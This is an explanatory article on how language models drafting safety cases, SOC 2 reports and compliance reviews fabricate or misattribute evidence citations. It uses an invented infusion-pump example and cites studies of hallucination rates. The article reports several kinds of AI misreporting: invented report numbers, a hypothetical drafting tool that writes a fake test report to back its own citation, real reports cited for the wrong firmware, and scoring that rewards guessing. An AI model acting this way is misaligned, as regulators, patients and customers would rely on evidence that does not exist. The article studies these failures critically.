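# Fabricated and misattributed evidence citations in AI-drafted assurance and compliance documents

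## What assurance documents are and what their evidence citations do

In an assurance document, someone argues or attests, from evidence, that a system, product or organisation meets a requirement. Engineers write them to persuade a regulator that an aircraft or a signalling system is safe enough to use. Software companies commission them to show customers that they look after data properly, and government departments pay consultants for them to find out whether a programme follows the law. Most people who act on these documents did not watch the tests or inspect the equipment, so they rely on the sources cited, such as a test report, an inspection record, a clause of a standard or a published study.

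### Three kinds of assurance document

The safety case is the kind of assurance document with the largest engineering literature. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for defence projects, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines it as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them. *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) attributes much of the spread to the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, when a North Sea oil platform exploded and burned.

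An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. Safety cases, security cases and reliability cases are all assurance cases, and they use the same method.

A SOC 2 report does a similar job but comes out of accounting. An independent accounting firm examines the controls of a company, usually one that stores or processes other firms' data, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Controls are the procedures and technical measures that should keep the data secure, such as who can log in, how staff approve software changes, and how quickly departing employees lose access. For a Type 2 report, the fuller form, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. The report contains a statement by the company's management, a description of the system, the auditor's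 opinion, and a list of the tests with their results. An entry in that list might record that the auditor inspected the access reviews for two quarters and noted no exceptions. The access reviews themselves stay with the company and in the auditor's working papers.

A commissioned compliance review has no fixed form. A public body or company hires a consultancy to judge whether a programme, computer system or set of practices complies with a statute, contract or policy, and the consultancy delivers findings and recommendations. The review may cite interviews and internal records, but much of what it cites is published material such as legislation, court decisions and academic articles, so its footnotes can resemble those of a legal brief.

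### From claim to evidence

An assurance case has three components. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, the evidence is whatever the author offers to support it, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. SOC 2 reports and compliance reviews have the same components but seldom label them.

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) identifies Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most common notation. In GSN, the engineer breaks a claim into sub-claims until each one is small enough for evidence to support it directly. Claims, called goals, sit in rectangles. The reasoning behind a breakdown, called a strategy, sits in a parallelogram. Each finished branch ends in a circle, called a solution, which contains a reference to evidence.

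The NASA memorandum *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* (McCardel, Holloway and colleagues, 2023), for example, discusses the claim that engineers have identified and adequately characterised the hazards of a particular aircraft. In GSN this claim would go in a rectangle. In the circle beneath it, an author might write "Aircraft Functional Hazard Assessment, issue 3", the title of an analysis of what happens when each function of the aircraft fails. The circle holds only the title and perhaps a document number, while the analysis itself is in a file store or records system.

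The analysis is an evidence item, which is something the author relies on. The words in the circle are an evidence citation, which is the wording an author uses in an assurance document to point to an evidence item and state or imply what it shows. In prose, the citation may be a footnote, a bracketed reference or part of a sentence ("testing confirmed that the brake engages within the required time").

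In GSN, authors mark a branch they have not yet developed with a hollow diamond, so any reader can see the gap. A circle looks finished whether it refers to a sound report, a poor one, or none, because GSN has no symbol to distinguish these cases.

Even a correct reference to a real document can leave it unclear what is being offered as evidence. Graydon and Lehman (2025) state in a NASA presentation, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, that "Evidence is Not an Artifact". An artifact is any product of the engineering work, such as a report, a log or a drawing. The statement addresses a loose use of the word "evidence" that Graydon and Holloway had already examined in *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass* (2015). They found that safety engineers seem to use the word for a process of finding something out, the information it yields, and the document that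 records that information.

McCardel and colleagues argue that something is evidence only for a particular claim, and only in combination with other beliefs about the world. In their everyday example, a rock on the floor beyond a broken window supports the claim that a rock broke the window, unless it was already there before the window broke. The hazard assessment likewise supports the claim about hazards only if competent people did it by accepted methods, the aircraft they assessed is the aircraft as built, and their assumptions about how a crew would respond are right. If the designers change the aircraft afterwards, the report no longer supports the claim, even though the report itself hasn't changed. Even when every condition is met, McCardel and colleagues accept the conclusion only as "very likely".

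A report supports a claim because it records what people did and what they found. A reader who accepts a citation without checking it assumes that the item exists, that the work took place as described, that it produced the result the author attributes to it, and that the result applies to the current version of the system. The word "evidence" encourages these assumptions. McCardel and colleagues point out that calling something evidence generally implies that it is true and that the inference from it is sound, before anyone has examined either.

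### Who writes, who signs, who checks and who relies

Four roles recur across these documents. The drafter writes the text. The signatory signs it and takes responsibility for it. A reviewer is anyone whose task is to check the document before others rely on it, whether a colleague, a signatory, an independent assessor, an auditor or a regulator. The relying party uses the document to make a decision. The table shows the usual arrangement, which varies between industries and countries.

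| Role | Safety case | SOC 2 report | Commissioned compliance review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | The developer's or operator's engineers, or consultants they hire | Company staff for the system description; the auditor's staff for the tests and results | The consultancy's staff |
| Signatory | A manager or engineer accountable for the system | Management for its own statement; the audit firm for the opinion | The consultancy, often through a partner |
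| Reviewer | Colleagues, an independent safety assessor, the regulator | Senior staff at the audit firm | Senior staff at the consultancy; officials at the client |
| Relying party | The regulator, the operator, and the people who work with the system | Customers and their own auditors | The client, and whoever later acts on the published report |

The division between the side that makes the case and the side that accepts it is sharpest in safety cases. Yu and colleagues, drawing on Tim Kelly, one of the originators of GSN, explain that a developer prepares the case and reviews it internally, and a certification authority accepts it if it finds no major flaw in the reasoning or weakness in the evidence. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) likewise assign the justification to the "risk owners", the organisations responsible for the hazard,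 and its assessment to regulators.

One person can hold two of these roles. A signatory who reads a colleague's draft before signing is also a reviewer, and a regulator both checks a safety case and relies on it. The drafter may not be closely involved in the engineering. A consultant may assemble the document from several other teams' material without first-hand knowledge of how it was produced.

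### Why readers accept citations without opening them

The size of an assurance document can make its citations slow to check. The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, according to Yu and colleagues, who credit these figures to *A Survey of Tool-supported Assurance Case Assessment Techniques* (Maksimov, Kokaly and Chechik, 2019). Chen and colleagues give the same numbers and call such a case typical. Neither of the later papers names the system, so the figures are better read as an illustration of how large these documents get than as an average. At one hour per document, a reviewer would need about ten working weeks to look at all the cited documents.

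Checking a cited item is also laborious. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering tools for safety-critical systems, explains that an assurance case refers to requirements, designs and analyses held elsewhere, so an evaluator has to trace each reference, find the item and review it. A change to any of those items can undermine the case, and someone may then have to repeat part of the evaluation. Kelly calls extracting arguments and evidence from such material "industrial archaeology". Yu and colleagues, following Kelly and the GSN standard, warn that this work can lead reviewers to carry out superficial rounds that address the argument's presentation but not its content. Most reviewers also know the system less well than its developers do, so they may find the right report and still miss what is wrong with it.

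Regulators openly accept some of this. Guidance on the website of the CAA, the UK's civil aviation regulator, lets assessors of safety cases for changes vary how rigorously they check and how much they sample according to risk. It outlines methods for doing so but does not formally define them, on the grounds that nobody yet understands well enough how to do it. Sampling is a reasonable response to 400 documents, but it means the regulator makes its decision without having followed some of the citations to their sources.

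Sometimes the reader does not have the cited evidence, or cannot get it. The UK MOD's guidance distinguishes the safety case, which brings together all of a project's safety information, from the safety case report, which summarises it. Someone who receives only the report has the citations but not the evidence they refer to. A customer reading a SOC 2 report is usually in a weaker position, because the underlying records are confidential and the customer has to trust that the auditor examined them.

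Reviewers also have a good reason not to check the cited evidence themselves. In a well-run project, a test report has its own author, checker and approval before anyone cites it. A reviewer who accepts the citation relies on that earlier process, much as a surgeon relies on a laboratory result without repeating the analysis. This works as long as a citation appears only when somebody had the cited item.

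Human authors have abused, or at least strained, this trust without help from software. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire after refuelling in flight over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people aboard died. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the official review of the loss, described the aircraft's outsourced safety case as a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe when it "manifestly was not". Its writers had missed obvious risks. He called the wider culture "paper safety". The Nimrod documents failed mainly in their analysis, which is a different fault from citing a report that does not exist, but their readers also had a thick, professional-looking document and little reason to check it.

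### Language models as drafters

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns which continuations are likely. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a legal essay on the use of these models by American government agencies, concludes that this process tends to produce plausible-sounding output, which agency staff must then review rigorously.

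Hallucination is the common name for false or unsupported output that a language model presents as fact. In an example from Graydon and Lehman, a Google search for safety cases for "PES", which in this field presumably means programmable electronic systems, returned an automatically generated overview that expanded the letters as "Personal Protective Equipment". The overview listed claims, evidence and arguments as the parts of a safety case, which is more or less correct, but then discussed masks and gloves. A safety engineer would spot the error, but somebody new to the field might well not, because the wrong part reads as smoothly as the rest.

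Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, reports that development teams already use these models to summarise test results and even to draft safety cases in the language that regulators require. This is a vendor's account of its own market and doesn't measure how common the practice is. Official interest is easier to document. Graydon and Lehman quote the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) roadmap for AI safety assurance, in which the agency foresees the automatic generation of documents that support certification. In a literature survey for NASA, they also found proposals to use models to write all or part of an assurance argument, suggest objections that might defeat an argument, and translate arguments into formal logic. Chen and colleagues, for instance, built a tool that uses a model to break a claim into sub-claims and lets the user accept or change the suggestions. Yu and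 colleagues tested models as reviewers of finished cases and advise that human reviewers are still necessary.

These tasks differ in how much the model has to supply. A model that summarises a test log is given the log, and an engineer can compare the two. Parasoft similarly recommends confining the model to sources that people can verify in all such drafting. A model that drafts a GSN argument down to its last level has to fill in the circles that cite evidence, and it can easily produce a title and document number whether or not the project holds such a document. The resulting citation may be fabricated, with no real evidence item behind it, or misattributed, citing a real report that does not show what the draft attributes to it.

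## The kinds of false citation and how to tell them apart

An evidence citation can be faulty without being fabricated or misattributed. It may contain a mistyped report number, or correctly reference a standard that its publisher has since withdrawn. A sound citation meets five conditions, and each kind of false citation fails to meet at least one of them.

| Condition | What has to be true | Name of the failure |
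|---|---|---|
| Existence | The item exists, and someone did the work it records | Fabricated citation |
| Identification | The title, number, author and date lead to that item and no other | Garbled citation |
| Content | The item contains what the author attributes to it | Misattributed citation |
| Applicability | The item covers this system, in this version and operating setting | Misattributed citation |
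| Currency | The item is still in force: nobody has withdrawn or replaced it, and it has not expired | Lapsed citation |

A misattributed citation points to a real item that does not support the claim. The item may not contain the stated result, or it may contain that result for a different product, version or use.

A reviewer has to check the conditions roughly in order, because a report has to exist before anyone can check whether it covers the right version. Garbled citations are awkward because the reviewer first has to work out which item the author meant. The reviewer then has to check that item against the remaining conditions, since it may not support the claim either.

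Evidence can meet all five conditions and still be weak. A test can exist, cover the right version and have produced exactly the result the author gives, but be too short to reveal the fault that matters.

### Six citations for an infusion pump

The following example is invented, including every document and clause number. An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Over-infusion means giving the patient too much of the drug or giving it too fast, which can be fatal with a strong painkiller. A manufacturer is preparing a safety case for a pump that runs version 4.2 of its firmware, the software built into the device. An engineer asks a language model to draft the part that supports the claim "over-infusion is mitigated", and the draft contains six citations.

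| Wording in the draft | What the manufacturer can find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Test report TR-118 shows that flow stops within half a second of the door opening." | The last report on file is TR-104. Nobody has tested the door. | Fabricated |
| "Test report TR-067 shows delivery within 5% of the set rate." | A genuine report with that result, for firmware 3.1. Engineers rewrote the motor control for 4.2. | Misattributed (applicability) |
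| "The pump has a separate over-infusion alarm, as clause 19.7 of the pump standard requires." | The standard is real. Its last clause is 17. | Fabricated |
| "Clause 12.4 of the pump standard requires a limit on the dose released when a blocked line clears." | Clause 12.4 is real and sets the loudness of alarms. | Misattributed (content) |
| "A fault tree calculation puts undetected over-infusion at 2 in 10 million per hour of use." | An engineer once drew the fault tree. Nobody has calculated anything from it. | Fabricated |
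| "Test protocol TP-22, completed in March, confirms that the pump rejects a tenfold dosing error." | TP-22 is real. It describes a test that the team plans to run next quarter. | Misattributed (content) |

The citation to clause 19.7 is fabricated even though the standard is real, because the author relies on the clause itself. Someone who searched only for the standard's title would find it and might not check the clause. The label "fabricated" is provisional until someone has searched the standard's text. If the requirement turned up in clause 17.9, the draft would contain a garbled citation to a real requirement.

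The fault tree and the planned test are close to the border between fabrication and misattribution. A fault tree is a diagram of how combinations of component failures could lead to a hazard, and engineers can calculate the hazard's probability from it once they have a failure rate for each component. The draft cites a calculation that does not exist, so the citation is fabricated. For the dosing error, the draft cites a real protocol that contains no results, so the citation is misattributed. If the model had written "the TP-22 test report" instead, it would have cited a document that does not exist, and the citation would count as fabricated. The label can therefore depend on a few words, but in either case somebody has to run the test or remove the claim.

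TR-067 is probably the hardest of the six to catch. A reviewer who requests TR-118 gets nothing and knows at once that something is wrong. TR-067, however, is a competent, signed report on a pump of the same name, and it contains the stated result. To catch the error, the reviewer has to notice the firmware version and know that the motor control has changed since.

None of the six is merely garbled or lapsed, but small changes would make them so. If the pump's TR-067 had covered version 4.2 and the draft had called it TR-076, the citation would be garbled. If the draft had cited a real and relevant clause from a superseded edition of the standard, the citation would be lapsed.

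### When a model writes the evidence as well

Suppose the drafting tool can also save files, and it creates a document called TR-118 with a date, a tester's name, a serial number and forty rows of plausible flow readings. The citation now leads to a document with the matching number, firmware version 4.2 and the stated result.

The citation is still fabricated, because nobody opened the door of a pump and measured the flow. The existence condition requires more than a file, since a file that exists only because a model wrote it gives a reader no information about the pump.

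An item is not fabricated just because a model wrote it. If a technician ran the door test and a model turned the readings into a report, the report is based on real measurements, and any mistakes in the write-up are errors of content. An invented report could look identical. Reviewers can tell the two apart by provenance, the record of where an item came from, who produced it, when, and for which version of the system. For the genuine report, that record should lead back to the test equipment and the person who used it.

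Academic papers already contain a simpler version of the problem. Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Ansari found that 29 of the citations involved "identifier hijacking", where a working link leads to an unrelated paper. A reviewer who checked only that the links opened would have missed these.

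Some false citations contain unfilled placeholders, which Ansari classifies as "placeholder hallucination". According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, one paper accepted at the same conference contained 15 hallucinated citations, some with identifiers that still ended in a row of Xs instead of digits.

The same marks can be innocent in an assurance document. Engineers often work from templates, where "TR-XXX" means that someone has yet to supply the number, much as a hollow diamond in GSN marks an undeveloped branch. Whether the citation is false depends on the sentence around it. "Door test: see TR-XXX" is unfinished work, but "TR-XXX confirmed that flow stops within half a second" asserts a result, and if no such test has taken place, whoever issues the document is issuing a fabricated citation. A model asked to complete the template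 may replace the easily spotted Xs with "118", which hides the gap.

### Garbled references and the KPMG report

Researchers disagree about whether to call a reference hallucinated when it cites a real paper but lists the wrong authors. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes this failure from a reference to a paper that does not exist. The benchmark *CiteAudit* (2026) always counts a reference as hallucinated if two or more of its details, such as the title and the authors, are wrong.

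*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, uses a much stricter definition. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no valid publication record and some of the reference's details were verifiably made up. A missing author or venue was not enough. A real paper cited with the wrong year and venue would therefore be a hallucination under *CiteAudit*'s definition but probably not under this one, so readers can't compare the two studies' rates without allowing for the difference.

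The same disagreement affects how to read the best-known example from a consulting firm, KPMG International's *Total Experience*, published in October 2025. The report is about customer service and "agentic AI", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It is closer to marketing than to assurance, but it uses endnotes to support factual claims about named organisations, as a compliance review would.

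GPTZero, which sells AI-detection and citation-checking software, analysed the report's 45 citations in 2026. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* reports that only five accurately point to real sources. Another 28 lead to a real source but have a paraphrased title or other false details, and the remaining 12 are too vague to match with confidence. A typical garbled entry names BNP Paribas as the author of "AI Integration: Transforming Financial Journeys". The likely source is an article about the bank, by someone else, called "BNP Paribas Accelerates AI Integration: What This Means in Practice".

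GPTZero uses the term "vibe citing" for references that are invented outright, fuse two real ones, or heavily alter a single real one. The term excludes errors that a person might plausibly make, such as a misspelling or a dead link. GPTZero argues that even when the cited source is real, the errors are too consistent to be human formatting mistakes, since a person would not keep paraphrasing titles and listing the subject of an article as its author.

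The number of KPMG's citations that count as hallucinated depends heavily on the definition. GPTZero counts at least 16, using a stricter test than it applies to academic references. Under its ordinary rules, which Shmatko and Esau set out in *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, a citation is fake if either the title or the authors fail to match, and GPTZero considers 40 of the 45 titles fake. If a citation counts as fabricated only when its source does not exist, none of the 45 is proven to be fabricated, because GPTZero found a probable source for 33 and could not settle the other 12.

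Despite that zero, GPTZero judged that many of the report's sources did not support the case studies that cited them. Of the 33 sources it could match, it rated 12 as supporting the case study, seven as partly supporting it and 14 as not supporting it. Only one of the five citations that GPTZero accepted as accurate supported the text, compared with 11 of the 28 garbled ones. Five is a tiny sample, and GPTZero says that it did not try to verify every claim, but the ratings show that a correct title can be little evidence that the source supports the claim.

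One of the five was an article about the bank UBS's use of a Microsoft AI platform. KPMG had the title exactly right, but GPTZero found no description of agentic AI in the article. Elsewhere, KPMG cited a 2019 press release from the Japanese railway company JR East for a claim about AI agents, but the release does not mention AI.

GPTZero has a product to sell, so confirmation from elsewhere is useful. When the *Financial Times* asked, several of the organisations concerned disputed KPMG's account of them, and their answers don't depend on anybody's definition of a hallucination. International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed* reports that UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways called its entry "not accurate" and Transport for London called its own "misleading".

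KPMG withdrew the report. In a statement that City AM printed in *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, KPMG said it was reviewing the circumstances of publication and expects staff to follow its guidelines on responsible AI use, including human checks of content and sources. In the statement, KPMG did not dispute GPTZero's count or say whether anyone used AI to write the report.

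Finding the source matters more to an assurance reviewer than the argument over terminology. A garbled citation is good reason to suspect that nobody had the source open when writing the sentence, so the source's content and applicability deserve a closer look than usual.

### Honest mistakes, lies and fraud

GPTZero defines a "vibe citation" as one that probably resulted from generative AI, and it infers this origin from the pattern of errors. Its example of an ordinary flawed reference changes the title "Deep learning" to "Deep leaning" and shortens Geoffrey Hinton's first name to Geoff. Its example of a hallucinated reference credits the same paper to "Samuel LeCun Jackson", a name apparently built from that of a real author. The inference is reasonable for an error like that, but Shmatko and Esau acknowledge that a flag from their software does not guarantee that a model produced the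 citation.

The five conditions describe how a citation relates to its evidence, not how it came to be false, and the same false citation can arise in different ways. In the TR-118 example, an engineer who ran the door test, wrote it up as TR-108 and mistyped the number has made a clerical error. She can produce the right report when someone asks for it. An engineer who accepted the sentence from a model without checking it has no report to produce, but may sincerely believe one exists. An engineer is lying if she knows that nobody tested the door and leaves the sentence in so that readers will believe it. If she does this to get the pump approved or sold, the lie may also be fraud, depending on the applicable law.

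Reviewers seldom see enough to tell these people apart. They can establish that TR-118 does not exist, but then they have to ask how the sentence got there, and even a clear sign of AI use leaves most of that question open. Kundu's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research* describes how GPTZero found a link with a ChatGPT tracking tag in reports by PwC Middle East, part of another large accounting network. The tag is strong evidence that somebody got the link from the chatbot, but it does not show whether the linked page supported the text or whether anyone read it.

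The same reports cited a survey of chief executives, but the footnote led to an article that did not contain it. They also cited a study of air quality in Riyadh that could not be traced to any journal. The survey footnote fails the content condition regardless of how the error arose. The Riyadh study may be fabricated, but it may also be unpublished or badly described. PwC Middle East said that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations".

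### Model output as "bullshit"

An engineer who passes on a model's invented citation in good faith is not lying, and it is hard to see how the model could be lying either. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that "hallucination" is also the wrong word, because it suggests a system that perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. The paper prefers Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit".

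Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes bullshit from lying by whether the speaker cares what is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter ignores it and may still happen to be correct. The bullshitter's deception is about what he is doing, as Frankfurt writes in a passage that Language Log quotes in *ChatGPT is bullshit*: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise."

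*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a critical response to Hicks, Humphries and Slater, explains their distinction between two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is up to. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it has no intention to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, human-like text. They hold more tentatively that it may produce hard bullshit too.

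The main objection is that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit does not transfer to language models. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* contends that it is a moral category for speakers, and that a language model is not the kind of agent it fits. *The Polite Liar* (2025) disagrees, treating bullshit as a way of producing statements that does not require a bullshitter. The answer depends largely on which part of Frankfurt's account is essential. If indifference to the truth is enough, the word can apply to a model. But Frankfurt also describes deceiving others about one's "enterprise", and that condition is difficult to meet without somebody who is trying to deceive.

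*Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a numerical index of a model's indifference to truth. It finds that training on human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's answers, correlates with more indifference and more "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead. If indifference varies with training, a lack of intentions alone can't explain it, since the model lacks intentions both before and after training.

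The concept is too broad to be much help to someone checking citations, because indifference to truth would be a feature of everything the model drafted for the infusion pump, including any correct citations. The reviewer needs to know that TR-118 is missing and that TR-067 covers the wrong firmware. Routledge makes a related complaint in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* and asks for concepts for specific faults in AI output instead of a blanket moral judgement. Paltering is one such concept, and the TR-067 citation resembles it because the report is real and its result is accurate, but a reader will take it to be about version 4.2.

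Frankfurt's idea fits the people around the model better. Hicks, Humphries and Slater themselves suggest that the bullshitter may be the user, who wants readers to believe the text and does not care whether it is true. A manager who signs the pump's safety case without opening any of the cited items may believe nothing false about the pump and not want to hide a defect. But readers take the signature to mean that someone has examined the evidence, and the manager knows he hasn't examined it.

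## Why language models invent or misattribute evidence

Suppose a model is drafting the infusion pump's safety case and has just written "Test report TR-". It has learned from many engineering documents that this is usually followed by digits, a verb such as "shows" or "confirms", and a result with a unit. The correct digits are in a file in the manufacturer's records that was not in the training data, so the model writes digits that look likely. Once it has written "118", it continues the text as though TR-118 exists, which makes it much more likely to add a plausible flow reading than to say that nobody has tested the door.

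References to published work can go wrong in the same way. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, asked Idaho National Laboratory's in-house assistant for the top five publications on "micro reactors". The assistant is based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered from its training alone. It listed four books and suggested looking in journals for more. It gave the wrong editor for one real book, and another book does not appear to exist. The list also leaned towards chemical processing equipment, although a nuclear laboratory would normally use the term for a small nuclear reactor. Lybeck and colleagues cite an overall hallucination rate of 1.5% for GPT-4o, which seems a poor guide to how reliable its references are.

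### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such errors statistically. Its central result concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern and so can't be worked out from other facts. The standard example is a person's birthday. A test report's number is much like a birthday in this respect, because even an expert on infusion pumps couldn't deduce whether the door test is report 88 or report 118.

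The argument uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once, Turing's method estimates a 200 in 1,000, or 20%, chance that the next birthday question concerns someone whose birthday isn't in the text. The model will get Einstein's birthday right because it appears often. For someone whose birthday never appeared, the model has 365 dates to choose from and no basis for choosing, so any date it gives will almost certainly be wrong.

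Kalai and colleagues call this share of one-time facts the singleton rate, *sr*. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, a model's error rate satisfies:

**err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

Here *err* is the probability that the model's response is false when questions come in the same mix as in training. *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday), or the smallest such number if questions differ. *N* is the number of training examples. *δ* measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to its favoured answers with how often those answers occur in the training distribution, and it is zero when the two match.

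With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With one million examples this minimum falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand the formula gives no useful minimum. So the simple version of the result, that a model's error rate is at least the share of facts it saw once, holds only for large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to roughly the singleton rate, so for large *N* the bound is close to the best achievable.

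A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question. It would then say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text, so *δ* would be large and the bound would no longer apply. Pretraining, the main stage of training on a large body of text, pushes *δ* towards zero because its objective is to match the frequencies in that text. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of the bound, without questions or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which opens with the problem of references to nonexistent articles.

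The proof compares writing with the simpler task of sorting true statements from false ones. Any model can do this sorting, though imperfectly, if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, minus some corrections. If nothing in the training text separates true birthdays from false ones, the model will sort them wrong about half the time, so nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong.

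The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each question has one correct answer chosen at random, and that there is only one way to write it. Kalai and colleagues expect real, messier text to produce more errors, so they treat the bound as a floor. Other assumptions limit how much it can explain about evidence citations:

- A reference is only partly arbitrary. Authors, journals and subjects go together, and a model can often predict part of a real title. The argument fits report numbers and identifiers better than it fits whole references.
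- The error rate is an average over the questions that training covered. A safety case is full of questions about a single private project, to which the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The error rate there could be far above the singleton rate.
- The bound covers base models, which is what pretraining produces. Most people use models that developers have trained further, and Kalai and colleagues themselves say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

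There is some evidence that models reference rarer works less accurately. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* cites a 2025 study by Niimi in which a model's references were more accurate for works that other papers had cited more often. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count, so going from 10 citations to 100 would help about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

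### Scoring that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers adjust how the model responds in a stage called post-training, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this aim. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of naming the right report scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores will favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, may still give "I don't know" less credit than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

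The paper proposes stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and the same guess, with a 10% chance of being right, has an expected score of −8, so the model does better to abstain. The paper argues from incentives and does not train models under both kinds of scoring to see whether their behaviour differs.

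Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, comes closer to a test by putting 900 questions on case law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models, some base and some post-trained. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had no correct source. Under a neutral prompt, post-trained models gave at least one fabricated citation in an estimated 34% of answers. That rose to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. A prompt that asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources produced about 45%, so length explains only part of the rise.

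The 74% figure depends on a correction to the checking procedure. Under the procedure Naboulsi registered in advance, the figure was 57%, still a large increase. The three base models fabricated less when asked for citations, but this seems to be mainly because they seldom cited anything. A fourth base model, added later, fabricated more.

The experiment shows that a request for citations causes fabrication, since only the prompt changed, but it doesn't show that rewards during training are responsible. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most steeply for obscure but real sources, and it did not. Most of the increase had also appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which models learn from example answers, before the stages that use preferences or rewards. On whether rewards are responsible, Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because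 the models may simply be following the instruction to cite.

### Rates without search

Researchers have measured how often language models invent references since the first ChatGPT models. Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports rates from 18% to 95% across this and other studies, depending on the model and on how researchers asked for the references.

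Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested how the wording of a task affects whether models invent citations. They gave four models without search access 144 questions, such as "What evidence supports...", from six fields and asked for a paragraph with a reference list. Each question came in five versions: a plain request for five citations; the same request with a limit on publication years; a survey-style request for eight citations; a request with an instruction not to claim access to memorised documents; and a combination of all three constraints. The models produced 17,443 citations.

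A program looked up each citation in two scholarly databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and scored the best match from 0 to 1. The title counted for 60% of the score, the authors for 20%, the year for 15% and the venue for 5%. The program treated the cited work as real if the score was at least 0.85, fabricated if it was below 0.60, and "unresolved" if it was in between. An exact title with entirely wrong authors would score at most 0.80, which would leave many garbled citations to real papers unresolved.

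| Share of citations confirmed to exist | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5-14B | LLaMA 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Limited publication years | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Survey style | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| No claims of memorised documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| All three constraints | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Between 36% and 61% of citations were unresolved, depending on the model and prompt. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, but could not settle the other 15. The program classified 16% of citations as fabricated for Claude Sonnet with the plain request and 55% for Qwen with the survey request, the lowest and highest rates, and the hand check suggests that the true rates are higher. The study did not test whether the real papers supported the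 text.

The limit on publication years did more damage than any other single constraint. The windows all ended in 2025 and typically spanned five years, and the models had probably been trained on relatively little text about such recent work. At most 2.6% of their citations had a year outside the limit, but most of the cited papers could not be found. An assurance drafter who asks for "test evidence for the current firmware" is making a similar request, and a reviewer who checks only that the dates and version numbers look right would miss the same failure.

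### Private reports, standards and empty slots

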